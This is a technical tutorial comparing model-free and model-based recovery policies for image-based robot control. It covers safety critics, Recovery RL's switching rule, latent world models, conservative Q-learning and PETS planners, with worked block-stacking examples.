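# Model-based and model-free recovery policies for control from images

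## What a recovery policy does and why images make it hard

A recovery policy is a second controller that takes over when a robot's main controller looks likely to cause an accident, steers the robot back to a safe situation, and then hands back control. This is easiest when the robot has exact measurements of its surroundings. Many robots have little more than camera images, so noticing the danger and getting out of it both depend on what a neural network can extract from pixels.

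Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, simulated a task that shows the problem. A robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. It has one camera on its wrist, another pointed at the table, and readings of its posture, but no measurement of where the blocks are. They trained a controller with a reward for progress and a penalty for failures. Over 1,000 random starting conditions, it removed the block safely in 58% of runs and failed in 41%.

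In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a penalty was also not enough to prevent accidents. The task was to lift a green block from between two red ones with a robot arm, and the controller knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs even though its reward penalized doing so. A policy trained on a single score that combines the goal and the penalty trades one off against the other, and sometimes grabbing the block despite the risk scores higher. More tuning of the penalty might help, but it is slow and has to be repeated for each new task.

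*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) splits the job between two policies. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial, error and reward.) The task policy pursues the goal without regard to safety, while the recovery policy only tries to avoid constraint violations, which are states the designer has forbidden, such as a collision or a toppled block. The split also makes the safety part reusable. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) tests learned safety policies on a camera-based block-pouring task with three different sources of task actions: a reinforcement learning policy, a policy that imitates 500 successful runs, and replays of a human operator's motions.

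### States, costs and data that contain accidents

At each time step the robot is in a state s, meaning everything about the scene that affects what happens next. It takes an action a, here a small movement of the gripper, and arrives in a new state s′. A record of one such step is called a transition. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each state.

Each state also has a constraint cost c, which is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. In the block task of Thananjeyan and colleagues, c becomes 1 and the attempt ends when any block leans by 15 degrees or more. A graded cost would also show how close a state is to a violation, but somebody would have to design it, and a yes-or-no label is much easier to supply.

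The robot's problem is then to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the risk below a limit:

maximise expected reward, subject to Q_risk(s₀, a₀) ≤ ε_risk

Here s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action, and ε_risk is a threshold between 0 and 1. Q_risk is the discounted probability of a future violation. The chance of a violation at each future step is multiplied by a discount factor γ_risk once for every step of delay, and Q_risk is the sum of the results. When γ_risk is 1, Q_risk is the probability that a violation ever happens.

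Recovery RL needs offline data to estimate that quantity before the robot starts practising. This is a batch of previously recorded transitions, some of which must show violations, though none has to show the task being completed. In the block task, 363 of the 20,000 transitions contained violations, compared with 3,466 of 20,000 in Image Maze, where an agent steers through a maze from images alone. The violations were produced crudely, by driving the agent at the nearest wall or by guiding the gripper towards the target block and adding random noise to its movements once it got close. On a physical robot, someone has to knock things over on purpose. Seo and colleagues did this with a real arm playing Jenga, and 90 of their 720 recorded runs were failures.

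### The safety critic and the switch

The function that estimates Q_risk is the safety critic. It comes from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and it satisfies this equation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

If the present state is a violation, c is 1, the second term vanishes and the score is 1. Otherwise the score is γ_risk times the average score one step later, where the average, E, is taken over the states s′ that might follow and the actions a′ that the policy might take there. For each recorded transition, training computes the right-hand side with a slowly updated copy of the network and moves the network's output for (s, a) closer to the result. High scores therefore spread backwards from a violation to the step before it, then to the step before that, whereas an ordinary classifier trained on the labels could only classify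 one moment at a time.

The critic's scores depend on which policy acts after the first step. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if much of the data comes from an unsafe policy, the critic can rate even a safe action as dangerous because unsafe actions followed it. They therefore trained their critic on a policy that the critic was already constraining. Thananjeyan and colleagues similarly use a critic that scores the combination of task policy and recovery policy that controls the robot.

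The switching rule is short. At every step the task policy proposes an action a_task, and the critic scores it:

- if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε_risk, the robot executes a_task;
- if Q_risk(s, a_task) > ε_risk, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy.

Because the critic scores the action together with the state, the rule can reject an unsafe action while the robot is still in a safe state. If the critic scored only states, the rule could intervene only after the robot had reached a dangerous one.

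The values of γ_risk and the threshold ε_risk determine how early the switch happens. If the proposed action is certain to lead to a violation k steps from now, its score is γ_risk to the power k, because each step in between multiplies the score by γ_risk. For Image Maze, with a recovery policy that plans with a model, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.6 and ε_risk to 0.05. Six steps before the violation, the score is 0.6⁶ = 0.047, just under the threshold, so the task policy continues. Five steps before, it is 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so the recovery policy takes over and has five actions in which to prevent the violation.

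Less certain accidents trigger the switch later. A 50% chance of a violation crosses the same threshold only four steps ahead (0.5 × 0.6⁴ = 0.065), and a 10% chance only at the last step. A threshold of 0.05 therefore lets the robot continue its task with more than a 5% risk of an accident, as long as the accident is a few steps away.

Starting recovery five steps before a failure may be early enough in a maze but far too late with blocks. Nakamura and colleagues recorded a run in which the red blocks had visibly fallen at step 28. Their learned safety function classified the blocks as impossible to save from step 14, when they began to tip. With the Image Maze settings, recovery would have started at step 23, nine steps too late. Starting at step 13 with a threshold of 0.05 would require a γ_risk of about 0.82 or more. This comparison is only an illustration, because the duration of a step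 differs between tasks.

Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic for several values of the discount factor γ_risk. They found that when it is too high, the estimated risk spreads across the whole map and safe states become hard to tell from unsafe ones. Raising the threshold to compensate loses much of the extra warning that a higher discount factor provides. For the block task with model-based recovery, they used a discount factor of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, which gives only six steps of warning.

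### Which action the task policy learns from

The switch complicates training for a task policy that is still learning. Suppose the task policy proposes a hard pull, the critic scores the pull as too risky, and the recovery policy eases the gripper back instead. The designer must then decide whether the training data should pair the resulting state and reward with the action the task policy proposed or the one the robot took.

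When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL relabels the transition for the task policy's training, storing the proposed action instead of the executed one with the observed result. Otherwise, the data would never show what follows from proposing a hard pull, and the task policy might go on proposing it indefinitely. In the relabeled data, a hard pull makes the arm ease back and gets it no closer to the block. The safety critic and the recovery policy train on the executed action because they have to learn what the arm's movements physically do.

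Opinions differ on which action to store. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, lists four options: the proposed action, the executed action, the proposed action with a penalty, or both the executed action and the penalised proposed one. It notes that storing the executed action gives the learner the correct reward for what happened, and suggests that this might suit off-policy methods, which can learn from actions other than their own. However, the task policy in Recovery RL is trained with an off-policy method, and it rarely completed the block task without relabelling. The effect was large, but it comes from one ablation on one task.

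Relabelling also has a drawback. The altered environment keeps changing during training because the critic and the recovery policy do, but the usual theory of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed environment.

### From pixels to a latent state

So far the state s has been a given. A robot with cameras has to construct a substitute for it.

An encoder is a network that compresses each image, often together with the joint readings, into a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers. The two camera views in the red-and-green block task contain 98,304 colour values, and Nakamura and colleagues used a latent state of 544 numbers in simulation. A latent dynamics model is a second network that takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Together, the encoder and the dynamics model form a world model. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues,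 2026) describes the usual training aim, which is for the prediction to match what the encoder produces from the next real image. Feeding each prediction back into the dynamics model with the next action produces an imagined future without putting real blocks at risk.

Model-predictive control (MPC) is one way to use such a model. The robot tries out many short action sequences in the model, picks the one with the best predicted outcome, executes only its first action, and plans again from the next image.

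All of this depends on the latent state containing the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. Images make this difficult in several ways, first because a single frame doesn't show some of the relevant quantities. For example, a frame of a leaning block does not show whether it is falling or settling back. Many encoders take two or more consecutive frames so that they can estimate velocity. Contact force is harder to estimate, because a firm grip and a crushing one can look identical.

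In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) measured how much such gaps matter on a real arm. In one task the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The safety policy lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with colour and infrared images, but failed in 85% of trials with colour images alone. In another task the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. Colour images showed a spill once there were grains on the plate, but could not show beforehand whether the bottle held rice. The colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one. With a touch sensor on the finger, the model made this error once.

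An image also doesn't give the distance to a failure. If a car has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre and its coordinates are known, an engineer can write a formula for how much room is left. No such formula exists for a leaning stack in a photograph, let alone a spill. Nakamura and colleagues instead train a classifier on latent states, using examples labelled safe or unsafe. The labels often come from a source other than the image, such as the simulator's record of each block's angle or a person going through the footage by hand. For a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a separate network to detect collisions from the robot's own readings and joint positions.

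High accuracy on those labels can be misleading. Kim and colleagues used a simple classifier to test how well the encoded colour images of the wax showed overheating. The classifier was right 87% of the time, but most frames were safe. With safe and unsafe frames weighted equally, its accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

An encoder can lose information about a hazard that is clearly visible in the image. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) had a ball roll through a small maze containing one block. The encoder received two consecutive frames, with the block clearly visible, plus the ball's position and velocity. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block sat, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The world model's latent states for the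 two scenes were almost identical, and a safety filter built on them separated none of the pairs. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs separated to 10%. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels reached 86%.

This is a small test with one world model, but it separates two problems that need different fixes. If the encoder leaves out the block, another encoder can extract it from the same image. But no encoder can extract information that the image never contained, as with the rice in the bottle, so the robot then needs another sensor or much more caution.

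### Where the model comes in

Model-free recovery uses no dynamics model. A network maps the current image directly to a recovery action, and it learns to do so from recorded transitions and the safety critic. Model-based recovery can use its model at run time, planning recovery actions with MPC whenever the switch is triggered. Alternatively, it can use the model only in training, where the policy learns from predicted futures, and then choose each action from the current latent state alone. (The check on the task policy may still predict one step ahead, as it does in the system of Nakamura and colleagues.) When the model is wrong, a planner still gets a new image before each plan, whereas a policy trained on the model's predictions has already learned the model's errors before the robot moves.

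## Model-free recovery: a policy trained to lower predicted risk

In the model-free version of Recovery RL, training adjusts the recovery policy's actions to lower the risk the safety critic predicts for them. It uses no demonstrations of good recoveries.

### One round of training

Thananjeyan and colleagues adapted DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a model-free algorithm for continuous actions introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DDPG trains two networks together, a critic that scores actions and an actor that picks them. The critic usually estimates future reward and the actor learns to raise it, as summarised in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), but in Recovery RL the critic estimates risk and the actor learns to lower it.

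One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions, in which each state s is a camera image.
2. Move the critic's output for each recorded action towards its target, which comes from the safety critic's equation.
3. Feed each image s to the actor, and score the action it returns, π_rec(s), with the critic.
4. Hold the critic still and change the actor's parameters θ so that this score falls.

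The fourth step uses the chain rule:

∇_θ Q_risk(s, π_rec(s)) = ∇_a Q_risk(s, a) · ∇_θ π_rec(s), with a = π_rec(s)

The first factor is how much the critic's score changes when the action changes slightly. The second is how the action changes with the actor's parameters. If moving the gripper a millimetre further left would lower the score from 0.40 to 0.37, the update makes the actor move the gripper a little further left when it gets a similar image.

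Steps 3 and 4 do not use the recorded action, so the actor can learn movements better than any in the data. It needs to, because much of the data shows a robot heading for an accident. But this also leaves nothing to keep the actor close to movements whose results have been recorded.

For images, the critic starts with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture to detect local patterns. The layers have 128, 64 and 16 filters, and each halves the height and width. On the surgical robot, they reduced the 9,216 colour values of a 48 × 64 image to 768 numbers. Two more layers process the action, another two combine it with the image, and a final function maps the output to a value between 0 and 1. The actor has similar image layers but outputs a movement.

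Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the critic and use the higher of the two scores, so an action counts as safe only if both copies rate its risk as low. Before the robot starts practising, they train the critic and the actor for 10,000 steps on the offline data. After that, they update both at every time step, drawing one batch of 1,000 stored transitions for both. With 20,000 transitions in storage, a new one has about a 5% chance of being in the next batch, so the policy usually learns from a new mistake soon, but not immediately.

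### What a single forward pass buys

When the switch is triggered, the robot runs the image through the actor once and executes the resulting action. It doesn't predict future images or compare action sequences. The critic is also fast. In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a recent model-free system, each check took about 1 millisecond in simulation and 2.6 milliseconds on a real arm.

The price is that the actor offers a single movement, and the robot executes it whatever its score.

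The physical tests of Recovery RL used only this model-free version. Guided by an overhead camera, the surgical robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching the obstacles. The offline data contained 6,000 transitions, 649 of them with violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that, over three runs, Recovery RL generally succeeded more often and collided less than either a learner without constraints or one whose training objective included the predicted risk.

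The recovery policy was never active in the collisions that did happen. The critic had not detected the danger, so a better actor would not have helped. In simulation, by contrast, the recovery policy was already in control for 72% of the violations in Image Maze and 95% of those in the block task. These figures also include cases where the critic detected the danger too late for any movement to help, so they don't show that the actor was at fault.

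### How the actor finds the critic's mistakes

The actor learns only from the slope of the critic's score, which is how much the score changes as the action changes. Training doesn't check this slope directly, because it only compares the scores of recorded actions with targets. The slope also shrinks when the score is close to 1, because the sigmoid at the end of the critic multiplies it by q(1 − q), where q is the score. This factor is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when q is 0.99. Other things being equal, an image scored 0.99 therefore has about 25 times less influence on the actor than one scored 0.5, even though it is predicted to be more dangerous.

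Missing data does more damage. Suppose the gripper is holding a block in a stack and has three possible movements, one of which nobody ever recorded:

| Movement | In the data? | True risk | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease back | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pull hard | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Twist | No | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The score of 0.05 is only the network's extrapolation from other images and movements. An actor trained to find the lowest score will twist every time and topple the stack it was meant to save, whereas a policy that chose at random would twist a third of the time.

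The mistake also affects the target for the previous step. With the discount factor of 0.75 that Thananjeyan and colleagues used for model-free recovery in the block task, an action that leads to this state gets a target of 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.04 if the robot would then twist, when the correct target is 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71. Because 0.04 is below the threshold of 0.25, the switch would let the robot continue into the dangerous state.

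This is a general problem with learning from a fixed dataset. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such errors by trying the action and observing the result. Recovery RL can do this too once the robot is practising, but here trying the action means knocking over the stack.

Using the higher of two critics' scores helps only if the second critic happens to rate the twist as dangerous. Kumar and colleagues tested the equivalent precaution for reward, taking the lowest estimate from a group of critics, on three sets of recorded data from a simulated hopping robot. Even with 20 critics, the estimates were about 2,500 to 885,000 too high. A risk score must lie between 0 and 1, so it can't be wrong by more than 1, but an error of 0.9 was enough in the example.

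### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is the remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose. It adds a term to the critic's training that lowers the estimated reward of actions the policy favours and raises that of recorded actions. For a risk critic the signs have to be reversed, since the dangerous mistake is now a score that is too low. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, did this, and trained the critic to minimise:

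α · (mean Q_risk of recorded actions − mean Q_risk of the policy's actions) + ½ · mean squared error against the targets

α sets the strength of the penalty, which applies to low risk scores for actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the data. The squared error covers only recorded actions, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as an anchor that keeps their scores near the targets. Unrecorded actions have no such anchor, so the penalty can change their scores a lot.

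In the example, let α be 0.1 and let the two recorded movements be equally common. While the actor prefers to twist, the penalty keeps raising the score for twisting, until the actor prefers to ease back. If each score can move independently, easing back settles at 0.30 and pulling hard at 0.80, with twisting somewhere above 0.30. (Each recorded movement shifts by α(π/p − 1), where π is how often the actor picks it and p is its share of the data.)

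The actor now makes the right choice. However, the score for easing back has risen above the threshold of 0.25, so the switch would stop the task policy from making the same harmless movement.

There is decent evidence that the penalty works on images, at least for reward. When Kumar and colleagues trained on 1% of the recorded play from several Atari games, CQL scored 61 in Breakout and the next best method scored 11. For risk, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods in simulated tasks, which included pushing an upright block without toppling it. Even when they set the permitted failure rate to zero, failures occurred early in training because the critic was not yet accurate.

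The method also depends on the data. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL did worse on two simulated walking and running tasks as the share of random data increased. Recovery data could be even harder to learn from. If every recorded movement near a tipping block ends with the block falling, those movements get high risk scores, and the penalty raises the score of any other movement the actor tries, so the actor has no low-risk option to learn. In the block-plucking task, a version of CQL that Seo and colleagues adapted as a baseline failed more often than their own filter, which estimates uncertainty explicitly.

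Shithil and Liu deal with this by recording a person steering the robot from near-failures back to safety, 200 times for a task in which an arm plugs in a USB connector. They then train the recovery policy with a successor of DDPG that lowers the critic's score while keeping the actor close to the demonstrated movements. This constraint limits how much the policy can improve on the data, but the data now contains recoveries worth copying.

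Their results also show that the recovery policy's effectiveness depends heavily on the critic. Three-hour training sessions on the real arm averaged 56 unsafe events without recovery and 35 with the recovery policy and an ordinary safety critic. The average was 15 with the same recovery policy and a critic that also triggers the switch when its score is based on little evidence.

### Safe SLAC: a world model that only supplies the state

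*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents Safe SLAC, which trains a policy on a world model's latent states but not on its predictions. The model compresses 64 × 64 images into a latent state of 232 numbers, and learns by predicting the next image, the reward and whether a violation occurs. The policy, a reward critic and a safety critic then train on latent states inferred from recorded sequences.

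Safe SLAC counts as model-free here because its policy does not learn from imagined futures. It uses a single policy to pursue the reward and avoid violations, rather than a separate recovery policy. The weight λ on the safety critic's estimate rises when the robot exceeds its violation limit and falls when the robot stays below it.

Hogewind and colleagues first considered setting λ from the safety critic's own estimates, but these were so biased that the policy never became safe. Standard corrections for biased critics did not fix the problem, so the researchers used the violations in each training episode instead.

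Safe SLAC learned a safe policy in nearly all of the six simulated navigation tasks it was tested on, with competitive rewards. It was compared with LAMBDA, a method from the same year that trains its policy on trajectories simulated by a world model. On one task, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA, but then kept improving. On another, a million steps of training took 10 hours and 14 minutes for Safe SLAC and 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware. On a third task, Safe SLAC slightly exceeded the violation limit with the standard settings.

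Both methods made little progress on a box-pushing task because the box blocked the robot's camera. These results are from 2022 and cover navigation, so they are weak evidence of how the two approaches would compare today on a robot arm.

### Which dynamics errors remain

A planner feeds each predicted state back into its model, so a small error in the first prediction can grow over later steps. Model-free recovery avoids this problem because it doesn't predict future states. Kumar and colleagues point out that in offline training, the critic's targets use only recorded next states, so the critic extrapolates only to unseen actions. Once the robot is moving, it can still reach states unlike any in the data.

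But the critic's scores still depend implicitly on the dynamics in its training data. If all the recorded blocks were heavy, the scores reflect how heavy blocks respond to a push, and a lighter block may topple from a movement that the critic rates as safe. Because there is no separate model of the block's motion to correct, the critic has to be retrained with new transitions from the lighter block.

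Errors can accumulate in the critic as well, because each target contains the critic's own score for the next step. If every target is off by up to δ, the final score can be off by as much as δ/(1 − γ_risk). This limit is about 2.9δ for the discount factor of 0.65 that Thananjeyan and colleagues used with model-free recovery in Image Maze. Safe SLAC's safety critic used 0.995, which allows an error of up to 200δ and may have contributed to the critic's bias.

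Avoiding predictions doesn't guarantee a better estimate of risk. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) predicts failures by running a world model a few steps ahead and, when it predicts one, hands over to a recovery policy learned from demonstrations. Replacing the predictions with Recovery RL's critic increased failures in all four simulated tasks. In a robot soccer task, the number of episodes with failures rose from 879 to 1,687.

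Replacing the learned recovery policy with a planner also increased failures in all four, to 2,023 episodes in soccer. Li and colleagues used object positions instead of images, and their planner chose the action sequence with the highest expected task reward among those it predicted to be safe. The planner in Recovery RL's model-based version instead looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted risk.

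## Model-based recovery: planning through predicted latent states

When the critic triggers the switch in the model-based version of Recovery RL, the robot uses MPC instead of an actor to look for the action sequence with the lowest total predicted risk.

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of this planner. In Image Maze, it predicts latent states. In the block tasks and the simpler navigation tasks, which don't rely on images, it predicts the robot's measurements with a group of networks called PETS.

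### The autoencoder and the forward network

The image model has three networks, arranged as in *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020). They are the encoder, the latent dynamics model (here called the forward network), and a decoder that turns a latent state back into an image.

The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each number in the latent state, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. Training minimises:

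reconstruction error + β · KL

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoded image is from the real one, pixel by pixel. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets its weight. For a single latent number, KL is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). It is 0 when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and 3.8 when μ is 2 and σ is 0.1.

The KL term matters for planning because the forward network's predictions rarely land exactly on a point from the training data. Without this term, the encoder could assign every training image its own isolated point, and a latent state between two points might decode to nonsense. The KL term and the random draws push the decoder to produce similar images from neighbouring latent states, so a slightly wrong prediction still decodes to roughly the right image.

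The encoder passes a 64 × 64 colour image (12,288 numbers) through eight convolutional layers, and the forward network has three hidden layers of 128 units. Thananjeyan and colleagues don't give the size of the latent state. *LS3* (2021), which describes another planner that works from images, uses a latent state of 32 numbers and reports that other sizes made little difference.

The encoder, forward network and decoder train together. The forward network predicts a later latent state, the decoder turns it into an image, and the loss compares that image with the one the camera recorded at that time. The encoder therefore learns latent states that the forward network can predict. *LS3* instead trains the autoencoder first, then trains the forward network on its latent states.

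During training, Nair and colleagues lengthened the model's predictions by one step every 50,000 iterations, for about 300,000 iterations. By the end, the model had been trained to predict roughly six steps ahead, but their planner used it to predict 15 steps ahead, and errors grow with the number of steps predicted.

The loss also gives every pixel the same weight. A block 8 pixels wide and 8 high covers less than 2% of the image, so a model can predict its motion badly and still achieve a low loss. To address this, Nair and colleagues had the decoder reconstruct the difference between the image and a goal image, which directs the model towards objects that have to move. This raised success rates by 10 to 20 percentage points in three of four simulated tasks.

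The same change could be harmful in a recovery policy. When an action sequence hit the wrong blocks, the goal-directed model did not predict the motion of those blocks at all, and these are the collisions a recovery policy has to predict. Recovery RL seems to reconstruct whole images instead, since its decoder can only output values between 0 and 1 and the difference between two images can be negative.

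### Adding up risk along a path

From the current state s_t, the planner looks for the actions a_t to a_{t+H} that minimise:

E[ Q_risk(ŝ_t, a_t) + Q_risk(ŝ_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + Q_risk(ŝ_{t+H}, a_{t+H}) ]

ŝ_t is the real current state and every later ŝ is a prediction. The horizon H is 10 steps in Image Maze and 15 in the block tasks.

Each score already covers any later collision, so this total counts the same collision several times and is not a probability. In Image Maze, where the discount factor is 0.6, a plan certain to hit a wall at step 10 has scores that rise from 0.006 to 1 and add up to about 2.5. If the plan instead hits the wall at step 3 and the later predicted states still look like collisions, the total is about 9.2. The planner therefore ranks plans with late collisions above plans with early ones, which is sensible for a robot that will plan again before the late collision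 happens.

Thananjeyan and colleagues do not specify whether the critic scores the predicted latent states directly or the images decoded from them. The only critic they describe for image tasks is the convolutional network from the model-free version, which takes an image. Decoding each prediction and scoring the resulting image would fit that description best, but this is an inference. Thananjeyan's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, gives the same description and omits the same detail. In *LS3*, by contrast, the constraint classifier explicitly takes latent states.

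A decoded image can be blurred or incomplete, so a critic trained on camera images may score it inaccurately. When Nair and colleagues ran a standard video-prediction model on recordings from a real robot, it left out the motion of a small spoon. A critic that scores latent states avoids the decoder, but Recovery RL retrains its image model after every episode. The same image then gets a different latent state, and the critic must be updated to match.

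### The cross-entropy method

The planner can't try every action sequence, so it uses the cross-entropy method, a search that narrows in on good candidates. In the version that Nair and colleagues give, it works as follows:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each action in the plan, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw 1,000 action sequences.
3. Run each sequence through the forward network and add up its predicted cost.
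4. Keep the 10 sequences with the lowest cost, and set the means and standard deviations to match them.
5. Go back to step 2, for three rounds in all, and return the best sequence.

Their cost is the distance to a goal image in latent space. Recovery RL uses the sum of risk scores instead.

An example with a single movement shows how the search narrows. Suppose the gripper can move left (negative) or right (positive), and the planner draws movements of −1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6 mm, with predicted risks of 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80. It keeps the two lowest-risk movements, which have a mean of −0.8 mm and a standard deviation of 0.4 mm. About 95% of the next draws will then fall between −1.6 and 0 mm, so almost none will move the gripper right.

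The search can struggle when there are two safe directions. For example, if moving 1 mm either way is safe but staying still is not, the movements the search keeps average to zero, which means staying still. Nair and colleagues return the best sequence, which at least keeps the robot from executing that average.

Planning this way takes far more computation than running an actor once. In their description of PETS, Thananjeyan and colleagues report using 400 sequences, keeping 40 and running five rounds, and they list no separate settings for images. With the 10-step horizon of Image Maze, these settings would require 20,000 predictions for every recovery action, plus the decoding if the critic scores images.

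### Why a planner might tolerate a flawed critic

Thananjeyan and colleagues hypothesize that the planner did much better than the actor in the block tasks because planning compensates better for errors in the critic. They do not work out the mechanism, but an example shows how it could happen.

Take the gripper holding a block in a stack again, with the block task's discount factor of 0.85. Suppose that pulling hard topples the stack at the next step, and twisting topples it one step later. The data contain no twists, and the critic gives twisting a score of 0.05 when the correct value is 0.85² = 0.72. The planner looks three steps ahead, and its model predicts the motion correctly:

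| Plan | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease back | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Pull hard | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.85 |
| Twist | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.90 |

An actor trained only on the scores in the "Now" column would learn to twist, but the planner eases back. After the twist, the model predicts a tilting stack and then a fallen one, and the critic scores both correctly because the data contain similar scenes. The wrong score lowers the total for twisting from 3.57 to 2.90. No single wrong score could lower it to 0.40, the total for easing back, because a score can't be off by more than 1.

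The search also avoids some of the actor's difficulties. It only needs to rank the plans, so it isn't affected by the critic's slope almost disappearing near a score of 1. When the critic improves, the next plan benefits immediately, without a second network having to learn from the change.

However, the example assumes that the model predicts a twist correctly even though its training data contain no twists either. The model may well generalise better than the critic, because every recorded transition contains information about motion, while only a small fraction show a violation. But the lack of twists in the data could still cause errors in both.

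The critic's errors also have to be isolated. If the critic scores every scene with a rotated block at 0.05, the total for twisting falls to 0.20 and the planner twists too.

### When the search finds the model's mistakes

Nair and colleagues warn that planners often exploit errors in a learned model, settling on actions that look much better in the model than they are. In the next example the critic is perfect and the model is wrong. The stack is already unsteady, so even easing back carries some risk. Jerking the block free would topple the stack three steps later, but the data contain no movement that fast, and the model predicts that the stack will settle:

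| Plan | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease back | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Jerk, as predicted | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Jerk, in reality | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.18 |

The planner jerks the block. An actor that had learned to minimise the same critic's score would ease back, because easing back scores 0.40 and the jerk scores 0.61. The critic correctly scores the jerk as worse, but that score is only one of four terms, and the three false predictions outweigh it. With the 15-step horizon of the block tasks, it would be one of 16.

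The robot gets a new image after the first step, and the critic then rates a continued jerk at 0.72. But the model will probably make the same mistake in the new plan, and by then it may be too late to save the stack by easing back.

Nair and colleagues proved how much error a planner can tolerate. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best plan and cᵢ the true cost of some other plan. A planner that picks the lowest predicted cost will choose a plan within ε of the best if two conditions hold:

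- the predicted cost of the best plan is off by less than ε;
- for every plan that is worse than the best by more than ε, the predicted cost is off by less than (cᵢ − c₁) − ε.

The worse a plan is, the larger the error it can have without being chosen. In the first example, twisting is 3.17 worse than easing back and the error is 0.67. In the second, jerking is 1.88 worse but the error is 2.48, so no value of ε satisfies the second condition.

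Nair and colleagues also tested which model errors matter most, by adding random errors to a perfect model on a simple navigation task with 100 candidate plans. Errors in its predictions for the ten best plans sharply reduced the success rate, while errors for the worst plans had almost no effect unless they were very large. They conclude that a model mainly needs to be accurate on good plans.

That conclusion is less reassuring for recovery, because the errors in the test were random and limited in size. A learned model can completely fail to predict that a stack will topple, and the planner then scores a terrible plan as highly as a safe one.

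Searching also makes rare mistakes matter more. Suppose the model badly misjudges 1% of random action sequences and rates them safer than all the others. The version of Nair and colleagues keeps 10 of 1,000 sequences, and about 10 of the 1,000 will be misjudged, enough to fill every place. The next round then draws new sequences close to the misjudged ones. If the search instead keeps 40 of 400 sequences, only about four of the 40 are misjudged, so the first round is less affected. But those four have the lowest totals, so later rounds may still move towards them.

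### PETS: five networks instead of one

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) offers some protection. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* as a way to learn from little data. On a simulated running task, it needed one-eighth as many samples as soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm that trains Recovery RL's task policy.

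PETS replaces the single forward network with several. Recovery RL uses five, each with three hidden layers of 200 units. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, so it can represent a movement with an uncertain outcome. The networks' predictions also tend to differ where data are scarce.

The planner accounts for both kinds of uncertainty by predicting many possible futures for each action sequence. It draws several possible next states from the predicted distribution, feeds each one back into the model with the next action, and repeats this to the end of the plan (*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2020). In the version that Thananjeyan and colleagues use, each future keeps the same network at every step. The cost of the plan is the average over all the futures.

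In the example of the unsteady stack, suppose four networks predict that it settles after the jerk and one correctly predicts that it falls. The average total is (4 × 0.70 + 3.18) / 5 = 1.20, still below the 1.30 for easing back, so the planner jerks the block. If two networks predict the fall, the average is 1.69 and the planner eases back. One correct network therefore isn't enough to change the plan here, and all five may make the same mistake because they learn from the same robot's experience.

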